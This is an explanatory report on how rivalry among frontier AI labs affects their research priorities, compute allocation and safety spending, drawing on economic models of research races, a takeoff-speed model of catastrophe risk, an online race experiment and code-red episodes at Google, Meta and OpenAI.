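# How competition among frontier AI labs shapes what they research and build

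## The labs, their research leaders and their stated aims

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available. In December 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American. Each has a research agenda, which is the set of problems it chooses to work on and the people and computing power it gives to each. The labs sell similar products to many of the same customers and recruit one another's staff, so each considers the others when it sets its agenda. How much this changes the agenda is harder to establish, because research leaders, investors and customers also influence it.

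Of the five labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have led on capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that topped the index between March 2023 and June 2026 came from one of those three labs. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the leading model scored 162, while xAI's best scored 156 and Meta's 155. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat both with 157. Even so, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and Epoch AI puts the smallest gap at four months.

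### How the labs earn money, and who owns them

Labs make money from their models mainly by selling subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT and by charging software developers per token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a list of vendors' published prices on the small technology site TecAdmin, gives the same price for the flagship models Anthropic and OpenAI released in November: $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic had charged $10 and $50 for its previous model. Google priced its new flagship at $4 and $20 from December.

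OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now has a commercial company with outside shareholders, Microsoft among the largest. Parekh (2026) reported in August in *AI*, an industry newsletter, that OpenAI aims to list on the stock market in 2027. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, counts Amazon and Google among its investors, and in August its bankers were already pitching its own listing. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which can fund research from search advertising, YouTube and its cloud business. Alphabet head Pichai and DeepMind co-founder Hassabis report in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Google's Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users. Meta funds its models with advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX bought it in early 2026.

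Google and Meta can therefore fund research for years from businesses that do not depend on having the best model. OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep persuading investors and customers, so a rival's success affects their budgets more directly. The companies also trade with each other. Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026) lists Google among the companies that have helped OpenAI expand its data centres.

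### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that labs use to train and run AI models. Three activities compete for it:

- serving customers, which means running finished models to answer their requests, and which brings in revenue at once;
- capability research, which aims to make models more able, through large training runs and many smaller experiments;
- safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm, for instance by testing whether a model will deceive the people who use it.

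A chip cannot train a new model while it is answering a customer's question, so how a lab divides its compute reflects its priorities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. India TV News reports that OpenAI aims to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. Despite this growth, training and answering customers still compete for chips inside a lab, because demand is also rising as newer kinds of model use far more compute for each answer.

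### Kinds of model and kinds of research

The best known of those newer kinds is the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The top score on Epoch AI's index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. A coding agent is a model that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision.

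Exploratory research is the kind most exposed to commercial pressure, because it has no planned product and its results are uncertain, so nobody can promise that it will make money. Projects that a lab's leaders have named as priorities are less exposed. One is the automated AI researcher, a planned system that would carry out AI research projects largely by itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it a priority in *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast. He added that OpenAI prefers to build a very general system, although concentrating on a single field would bring faster progress in that field.

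Three more terms describe what rivalry may do to these choices. A code red is an internal order to move staff to one urgent priority and postpone other work. Convergence means that rival labs start working on the same kinds of projects. A neolab is a new research company, usually founded by people from a large lab, that puts research before products.

### Who decides

A chief scientist sets a lab's long-term technical direction, but the powers that come with the title vary. Pachocki told the OpenAI podcast that he is responsible for the company's research road map, but other people's powers affect it just as much. Parekh, relaying an account in The Verge, writes that Sam Altman remains chief executive and that Greg Brockman, the president, runs daily operations. Uday Ruddarraju, who took over OpenAI's compute organisation in November, reports to Brockman. In July the company's head of safety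 was reportedly leaving, and Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. If that arrangement stands, one person weighs capability research against safety research before any dispute reaches the chief executive.

In Google's 2026 reorganisation, Demis Hassabis moved from running Google DeepMind to being its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, with an advisory role in models and research. Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the app, and reports to Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's chief scientist therefore does not run its main AI lab, whereas OpenAI's chief scientist describes himself as the person who picks the technical bets.

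| Lab | Chief executive | Chief scientist | Head of research | Research head answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Jakub Pachocki (2025) | Mark Chen, chief research officer (2025) | Not confirmed |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, as senior vice president | Demis Hassabis, for all of Alphabet | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Jared Kaplan, chief science officer (2025) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
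| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shengjia Zhao, for its superintelligence lab (2025) | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg (2025) |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Entries with 2025 in brackets are based on an appointment or statement from that year and may be out of date. The OpenAI entries need the most caution, given how many senior people left the company in 2026.

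### What the labs say they are for

OpenAI's mission, as stated in its 2018 charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta wants to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. xAI's stated goal, when it was announced in 2023, was to understand the true nature of the universe.

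A mission as broad as benefiting humanity rules out very little. A coding agent, a video generator and a cancer drug could all count, so nobody can show from the mission alone that a lab has abandoned it. Narrower promises are easier to check. Hassabis told his staff in 2026 that "the No.1 application of AI should be to improve human health", and he meant to give more of his time to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Outsiders can look at the money and staff committed to that aim and the medicines that result.

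Rivalry can also be part of a lab leader's mission. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarizes the journalist Kevin Roose's book about the people who run the leading labs. In this account, Amodei likens himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and thought America had to build the bomb or control it before Nazi Germany could. If so, wanting to stay ahead of reckless competitors is part of why Amodei builds AI at all. Hassabis, by the same account, once expected scientists and world leaders to govern the development of AI in a single lab and to show it to the public only after solving the big problems. This is one journalist's summary of another's interpretation, so it is weak evidence of anyone's motives, but it is a reason not to treat competition and stated aims as opposites.

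### How close the contest is

In 2026, Epoch AI measured how long each record-setting model stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days. Seventeen models took the lead after it, up to June 2026, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. At the median rate, the top model changes about seven times during a year-long research project.

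Those figures count models, and a company that overtakes itself starts a new lead. Worked out by company from the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's September data, the record is different:

| Company in the lead | From | Days until another company took over |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
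| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Still ahead on 1 September |

First place passed from one company to another nine times, counting when Anthropic displaced OpenAI's GPT-4. From then until June 2026, OpenAI held first place on about 80% of days, and Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days. The common description of a lead that changes every few weeks fits individual models much better than companies.

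Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, with Anthropic's model ahead on software engineering. By 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the lead than any Gemini model since February. On 11 November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The lead has therefore passed from one company to another at least two more times, for a total of eleven. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra six days later, so the ranking may have changed by December. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a separate scorecard, also ranked Fable 5.2 first in November, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according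 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change at the top, and Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run by 0.3 points, on estimates that are uncertain by several points either way. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) set out a new way of computing the whole index. These revisions can change the order. In June 2026, one edition has GPT-5.5 Pro still narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5, and a later edition has the order reversed. The rankings also depend on when labs release their models, so they can miss a better one that a company has finished but not released.

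### Three questions, and why they are hard to answer

A lab's research also depends on which projects get priority, who decides, and what happens to its stated aims under commercial pressure. In 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* that OpenAI had downgraded or closed exploratory projects in video generation, hardware and AI for science, and had shifted its focus to business customers and revenue. Pressure from Anthropic would explain this, but so would the planned stock-market listing or a sincere judgement by OpenAI's leaders that the projects were not working. Settling the matter would require comparing OpenAI with a version of itself that had no rivals, which is impossible.

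Every kind of evidence is limited in what it can show about how AI labs would behave without competitors. An economist's model can remove the rivals, but its results depend on its assumptions. An experiment can remove them too, though the participants do not run AI companies. Research leaders know why they chose a project but have reasons to describe the choice favorably, and labs leave out of published papers whatever they prefer to keep secret. Release dates, budgets and resignations come from the real companies, but only from years in which they already had competitors.

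## What economic models and a controlled experiment predict

Glenn Loury in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, modelled patent races in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it takes the prize. A firm that spends more has a better chance of a breakthrough at any given moment. Hill and Stein explain in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) that past spending doesn't affect this chance, so firms in these models learn nothing as the race goes on and have no reason to change their plans.

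In these models, rivals usually put too much research into the invention. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) gives a short version of the reasoning. Suppose m researchers work on a problem worth z, each has a constant chance λ per year of solving it, and r is the discount rate (how much less a prize is worth for each year of waiting). Each researcher then expects zλ/(r + λm). A newcomer expects the same amount but adds less than that to the total, because part of the newcomer's expected reward comes from reducing the other researchers' chances of winning. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a group that would need two years on average, the newcomer expects six times what the newcomer adds. Firms keep joining until the expected reward falls to the cost of entry, which leaves no expected profit.

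A patent-race model includes only one project, so it can explain why a lab spends so much but not which research the lab gives up to keep pace with a rival.

### Two labs and two projects

Suppose two labs each have enough staff and compute for one project. Each can try to build a coding agent worth 100 or a disease model worth 70, which would help scientists find treatments. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, independent of the other lab's result. If both labs succeed at the same project, they split its value.

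If both labs choose the agent, each has a one-in-four chance of succeeding alone and collecting 100, and a one-in-four chance of succeeding alongside its rival and collecting 50. Each lab's expected payoff is therefore 25 plus 12.5, or 37.5. A lab that switched to the disease model would have it to itself but would expect only half of 70, or 35, so neither lab switches. Together they expect 75, although they would expect 85 if each took a different project.

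Each lab's choice is sensible given what the other is doing. The loss arises because a lab that joins its rival on the agent has an expected payoff of 37.5, but only 25 of that adds to the two labs' combined total. The other 12.5 comes from the rival, whose expected payoff drops from 50 to 37.5.

The outcome depends on how much the disease model is worth:

- Below 50, both labs build the agent, and this is also the best use of two teams, since a second attempt at the agent adds more than a first attempt at the disease model.
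- Between 50 and 75, both labs still build the agent, but they would expect more in total if they divided the projects.
- Above 75, one lab leaves for the disease model without any prompting.

Hopenhayn and Squintani give the general rule. Let p be the chance that one researcher solves a problem and q the chance that at least one of two does. Two rivals both work on the better problem when half of q times its value is at least p times the value of the other. A planner who wanted the largest total value would put both on the better problem only when (q − p) times its value is at least p times the value of the other. As long as q is less than twice p, half of q is larger than q − p, so rivals double up whenever the planner would and sometimes when the planner would not. With p at one half and q at three quarters, the limits are 75 and 50.

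The labs in this example could value medicine highly and still not work on it. Suppose a cure-finding model were worth 200 to a lab, but each attempt had only an 18 percent chance of working. A lab would expect 36 from an attempt, still less than the 37.5 from coding agents, so both would go on building coding agents. The 200 counts only what the lab can collect, which may be a small part of what patients would gain.

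A third lab would do better on the disease model, where it would expect 35 alone, than on the agent, where three labs would expect about 29 each. Two labs on the agent and one on the disease model is also the best division of three teams, so the third lab adds a project without adding waste. In this example, a crowded market is less of a problem than a market with two labs and one prize much larger than the others.

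### Crowding, and solving good problems too early

Hopenhayn and Squintani's full model has a large number of open problems and a fixed number of researchers, who move between problems until every problem still being worked on pays the same. They assume that an innovator receives the whole social value of an innovation, so the waste they find comes only from crowding, not from benefits that a firm cannot charge for. Too many researchers work on "hot" lines, those with the highest expected return for each unit of research, and too few work on the rest. An easy problem can be hot even if its value is modest, so the model also allows for a rush towards small improvements.

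In a rough calculation for the case where researchers cannot move on after a discovery, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the best allocation would be worth at most about 20 percent more than the competitive one. They think the loss from competition can be far larger when researchers do move on. Part of the added loss is the cost of moving, which everyone who lost the race has to bear at the same time. The rest comes from timing. A good problem that nobody solves this year can still be solved next year, and a planner would take that into account, but a researcher who expects rivals to solve it has little reason to.

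Their example of the timing effect has two researchers, two periods and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, a researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. With a single period, the expected total is the same whether both work on the more valuable problem or each takes a different one. With two periods, starting on different problems gives an expected total of about 2.55, against 2.50 for starting together on the more valuable one. But if one researcher has chosen the more valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from choosing it too and about 0.90 from choosing the less valuable one.

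Two of these assumptions matter for AI labs. The first is that the supply of researchers is fixed, which is roughly true of people who can run a frontier training project, since the labs hire them from each other. The second is that either switching problems uses resources or extra people on a problem get in each other's way. When neither is true, Hopenhayn and Squintani find no waste, because everyone works on the most valuable problem, solves it and goes on to the next. A team that loses the race for a coding agent probably keeps most of its training code and know-how, so switching may take few resources, which would reduce the waste from this source.

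Patents would not prevent the crowding, because they reward a solution but give nobody a claim to a problem before it is solved. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less profitable lines with grants and prizes, partly paid for by levies on monopoly profits. They also describe a 2019 model by Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, in which firms invest too much in the more profitable project and too little in the more socially useful one. A merger reduces the first problem but not the second. In the example above, a merged company would divide its two teams and expect 85, but it would still value the disease model at 70, whatever its value to patients.

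### Easy projects and projects that pay

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) focuses on that gap between what a firm earns and what society gains. Researchers in its model can switch projects freely and do not duplicate one another's work, so the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe need not arise. Firms still choose projects badly, for two reasons. They race to make easy but less valuable discoveries because a rival will soon make them otherwise. They also work on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the social value. Depending on which effect is stronger, a market can produce research that is too incremental or too radical.

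An earlier abstract of the paper, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), contains a stronger claim about policy. To set the direction of research correctly, a policy has to account for inventions that nobody made because firms chose other projects. Patents and prizes reward only inventions that exist, and according to the abstract, they may leave society worse off than having no policy. Anyone studying AI labs faces the same difficulty, since the projects that labs passed over leave few traces.

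Larger rewards may worsen the choice of research projects. In *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) examine what happens when the value of an invention suddenly rises, as it did for Covid-19 treatments. Higher payoffs attract more innovators and increase total research, but the tighter race shifts effort towards less promising inventions that are quicker to finish. They estimate the size of this distortion from the vaccines and therapeutics that firms developed in the pandemic, and from the choice between new and repurposed compounds. If the market for coding agents works the same way, its growth would pull labs towards projects they can ship within months.

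Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) adds the problem of inventions that will be useful only later. If a firm develops an alternative technology before anyone needs it, someone else will probably have improved on it by the time customers want it, so the firm earns little from its early work. Firms therefore concentrate on technology that pays now, and research has less variety than would be best for growth. Acemoglu's partial remedy is a mixed group of researchers, whose different interests or beliefs lead some of them to choose projects for reasons other than profit. By the same reasoning, a research leader with unusual tastes who sets a lab's agenda can add variety that the market would not pay for.

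### Hurried work in structural biology

Hill and Stein measured the effects of racing among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank. The data bank scores each structure for how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used what scientists could know about a protein beforehand, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They call this prediction the project's potential.

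In their model, scientists see the potential, compete to start the best projects, and then decide how long to let the work mature before publishing. Waiting improves the result but gives a rival time to publish first. The projects with the most potential attract the most competitors, so scientists rush those the most. Comparing proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, Hill and Stein found that:

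- a priority race was 4 percentage points more likely, an increase of 60 percent;
- scientists finished more than two months sooner;
- quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins score lower just because they are harder to solve. Controlling for difficulty barely changed their estimates. They also compared ordinary teams with structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, against more than four fifths for everyone else. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should drop with potential just as steeply for these groups, but it drops less. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers thought they faced.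 Those who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and make fewer quality checks.

Most of the cost came from repeated work. Later teams recovered most of the missing quality, but nearly always by running a new experiment, which cost around $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion with a wider range of cost estimates.

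This is better evidence than a model that racing lowers quality, because it comes from measured results of real races. In other ways, it is less like competition among AI labs. A protein structure is a single well-defined job that a later team can redo. Being first brings a scientist credit but no customers. Hill and Stein studied how carefully teams carried out a project, so their data do not show whether competition kept anyone from starting a different one.

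### When rivalry widens the range

In all of these models, two labs that succeed on the same project share a valuable prize. Duplicating becomes much less attractive if they compete away each other's profit. In the example with two labs, suppose that when both succeed with a coding agent, they cut prices to win customers and each ends up with only 10. A lab that duplicates now expects 27.5, less than the 35 it would get from the disease model, so it switches. Both labs build the agent if each would keep more than 40 when both succeed, and below that they choose different projects.

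*Research Joint Ventures* (2022) sets out a general version, in which two firms choose among projects that range from cheap to expensive. Both invest in the cheapest and neither in the most expensive. Some projects in between repay their cost only if one firm makes the discovery alone, and exactly one firm invests in each of these. The more a firm gains from escaping competition by innovating alone, the more expensive the projects some firm will take on, which widens the range of projects and raises the chance of an innovation. In most standard models of markets with a few sellers, tougher competition also makes catching up less valuable, which reduces duplication.

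How hard the labs compete after they succeed therefore matters a good deal. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI charged identical prices for their new flagship models, and Google then set its price at half that. According to this model, similar products at falling prices would push labs toward different research. But prices do not show how much profit each lab keeps, so they are not enough to tell which side of the tipping point the labs are on.

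Rivals on the same project may also choose different methods. Andrews's *Two Ways to the Top* models firms that race to offer better versions of one product, using either an ordinary method or what he calls a crazy one. When the crazy method becomes cheaper, a follower that is far behind works harder. A follower that is close behind works less hard, partly because falling far behind is now less harmful. On this account, a cheaper long shot is more likely to spur on a lab that trails by a wide margin than one that is nearly level.

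*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that use AI in their own research, as the frontier labs do, and finds that AI can make them more or less ambitious. Firms in the model innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often but gives a larger advance, and AI helps most with these combinations. AI also helps competitors, so the next innovation comes sooner and an innovator has less time to profit from its lead. When AI does only a small part of the research, its help with distant combinations can outweigh the shorter lead, and firms become more ambitious. Past a certain level of automation, under some conditions, the shorter lead matters more and firms return to incremental work. The median record-setting AI model has held first place for about seven weeks, which leaves little time to earn back the cost of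 an ambitious failure, though a model's place on a benchmark is only a rough measure of how long its maker profits from it.

### The speed of the race

A lab also has to decide how fast to go, and this affects every kind of research because all of it draws on the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model around the division of compute. Each lab's shares have to satisfy

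i + x + s = 1

where i is the share that serves customers, x is the share for capability research and s is the share for safety research. Capability, F, then grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F starts at 0, when a model can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when a model outperforms human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between them the takeoff period. K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is research productivity, which Gan assumes rises tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. He sets ε at one half, so a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace.

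Labs also face a risk of catastrophe, which Gan calls the hazard. It comes from using powerful models and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the hazard at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

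Speeding up lets a lab collect its reward sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize that only one lab can have. With three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own frontier adds. Gan expresses these incentives as the reduction in hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a rule that bound all the labs, a reduction of 0.25 percent would justify the month. A racing lab would require 8.3 percent, or 33 times as much. The discount rate accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that figure, the hazard that falls on rivals accounts for 0.50, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5.

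| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

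The top row contains the model's inputs. Gan imposes the 50 percent research share and takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that presents them as judgements. He then adjusts how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds until racing labs choose 50 percent. The other rows follow from those choices, so the paper is not evidence that labs spend half their compute on capability research or that racing carries a 75 percent chance of disaster.

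The claim that the contest explains most of the race also depends on Gan's assumptions. He sets the discount rate, the number of labs and the research share, and attributes whatever they leave unexplained to the contest, as he acknowledges. The size of the contest's effect depends on which force he removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the hazard that labs impose on each other closes 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If he assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average drops to 44 percent, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. If that chance is below about 12 percent, or takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, he cannot get labs in the model to choose the 50 percent research share.

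The 69-month figure depends on another odd assumption, that compute keeps doubling whatever the labs do. After 69 months each lab would own roughly 2,900 times the compute it began with, having devoted almost none of it to better models. Real investors pay for data centres largely because they expect better models, so a long slowdown would probably also slow the growth of compute. Gan lists this among the limits of his model, along with leaving customers' payments out of the labs' goals. Because of that omission, when he raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs put the remaining 75 percent into capability research and serve no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this for long, because they need revenue to keep buying compute.

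Other models of AI races reach different conclusions about how a rival affects a lab's behavior. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman show how the value of finishing first can weaken a team's incentive to be safe. According to Gan, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. In that model, the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they have more trouble keeping to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. Gan cannot test whether danger would stop a race in this way, because his model assumes a race from the start and each lab chooses one research share and keeps it.

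The effect of more labs depends on whether each new lab brings its own resources and whether it adds danger. In *The AGI race and existential risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more labs moves resources towards speed. In Gan's model, every new lab brings its own compute, and each lab races harder, as the table shows, as long as the danger to the industry stays the same when another lab joins. If each new lab adds danger, the labs may put a smaller share into research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

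In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone would not do much. If it cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would go from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry would get 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a rule for everyone would bring. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave the incentive to race in place. Publishing every capability finding immediately would work as well as a common rule in his model, since no lab could then get ahead, but the labs would have to want to publish. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study firms that divide their resources between developing a product directly and researching a new technology that would speed it up. If the reward for winning is too large, a firm that finds the new technology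 may keep it secret, which slows innovation for everyone.

Gan's paper uses a single number, x, for all the research that makes AI models more capable. A lab in his model therefore cannot choose between a coding agent and a protein model, or cut exploratory research in particular. His results are about the pace of that research and how much compute it takes from customers and safety, so they complement the economic models of research direction but cannot replace them.

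### Racing in an online game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants on Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and analysed 338 of them. Of these, 44 percent came from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against another participant's company, and in each round both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned it more that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points.

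Choosing Unsafe more often also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent treatments, and added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the first results.

In the planned tests, participants chose Unsafe about equally often at 60 and 90 percent, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, and a separate measure of their risk preference did not predict their choices. The 10 percent treatment differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper's regressions and discussion indicate that participants chose Unsafe more often at 10 percent, as one would expect, but one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

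The headline result comes from analyses that the researchers decided on afterwards. The stronger finding is that players copied each other: the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times higher, depending on the regression, when their opponent had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed regression, being one step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the round before. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and leaving out each player's opening move raises the p-value to 0.113. In the same regression, being ahead made participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Both the copying and the effect of position fell just short of significance in the analysis that the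 researchers had registered in advance.

Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies, including strategies that copy the opponent's last move. The simulation reproduced the general pattern across the treatments. It fit the data best with a lot of random behaviour, so it supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

Labs face different conditions from these players. A participant sees the rival's exact position, risks only a payment and plays one opponent for about nine rounds. Unsafe is always the faster choice, so the game leaves out safety work that helps a company sell its product. A setback in the game harms only the player who suffers it, but a failure at a real lab could also harm its rivals and the public. Some participants may also have chosen without working out the stakes. Under the game's rules, two players who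 always chose Unsafe at the 90 percent level would expect about 7 points each after nine rounds, while two who always chose Safe would expect 59, yet Unsafe choices were common at that level. A company with a board and a finance department might calculate better, but its investors would also mind losing the lead.

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the size of the private risk but kept the competition the same, with a rival in every treatment. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to what a competitor does, but not whether having a competitor makes them behave less safely. The survey experiment in *Race to the Bottom* did vary competition and used working scientists, but they only reported what they would do. Players in the race game chose between safe and unsafe work on one technology and never had to decide which technology to build.

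## What labs changed when a rival moved ahead

Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game could see after every round who was ahead. Frontier labs learn much the same from benchmark scores, app downloads and sales, and since 2022 Google, Meta and OpenAI have each moved staff or changed leaders after falling behind a rival. These episodes show what companies did with real money at stake, but each has other possible causes, such as cost, investor pressure, a technical failure or one person's wishes.

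The known episodes are also a biased sample, because outsiders usually learn of a code red only when someone leaks the memo or an executive talks about it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared several others before the well-known one in December 2025. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) attributes some of the earlier ones to threats from China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. When a lab studies a rival's release and changes nothing, the press usually doesn't report it. The cases below are therefore weak evidence of how often labs react.

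| Response | Lab | What came before it | What the lab did | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | Google | OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 | Code red, then a merger of its two AI labs | Press accounts and later remarks by Pichai |
| June 2025 | Meta | Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April | New superintelligence unit under an outside hire | Company announcements |
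| 1 December 2025 | OpenAI | Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November | Code red to improve ChatGPT | Leaked memo, which executives then discussed in public |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Code won over software developers | Closed the Sora video app and turned to coding and business users | Company announcement and leaked remarks to staff |
| 5 August 2026 | Google | Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April, and Google's own flagship ran late | New head for Google DeepMind | Company statement for the appointments, unnamed people for the reasons |

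### Google after ChatGPT

Google researchers had devised the transformer, the network design behind large language models, so ChatGPT's success was an awkward surprise for the company. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that Google declared a code red and that chief executive Sundar Pichai warned of a threat to the future of Search. Goldman was writing three years later and cites no memo, so the scope of Google's code red is less certain than that of OpenAI's.

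Pichai said at a conference in 2025 that Google had a chatbot in development and "in a different world" would probably have launched it a few months later. He said it still had too many faults for people to accept it from Google. If he is right, ChatGPT changed the timing of a release that Google was going to make anyway. But he has an obvious reason to make the gap between Google and OpenAI sound small.

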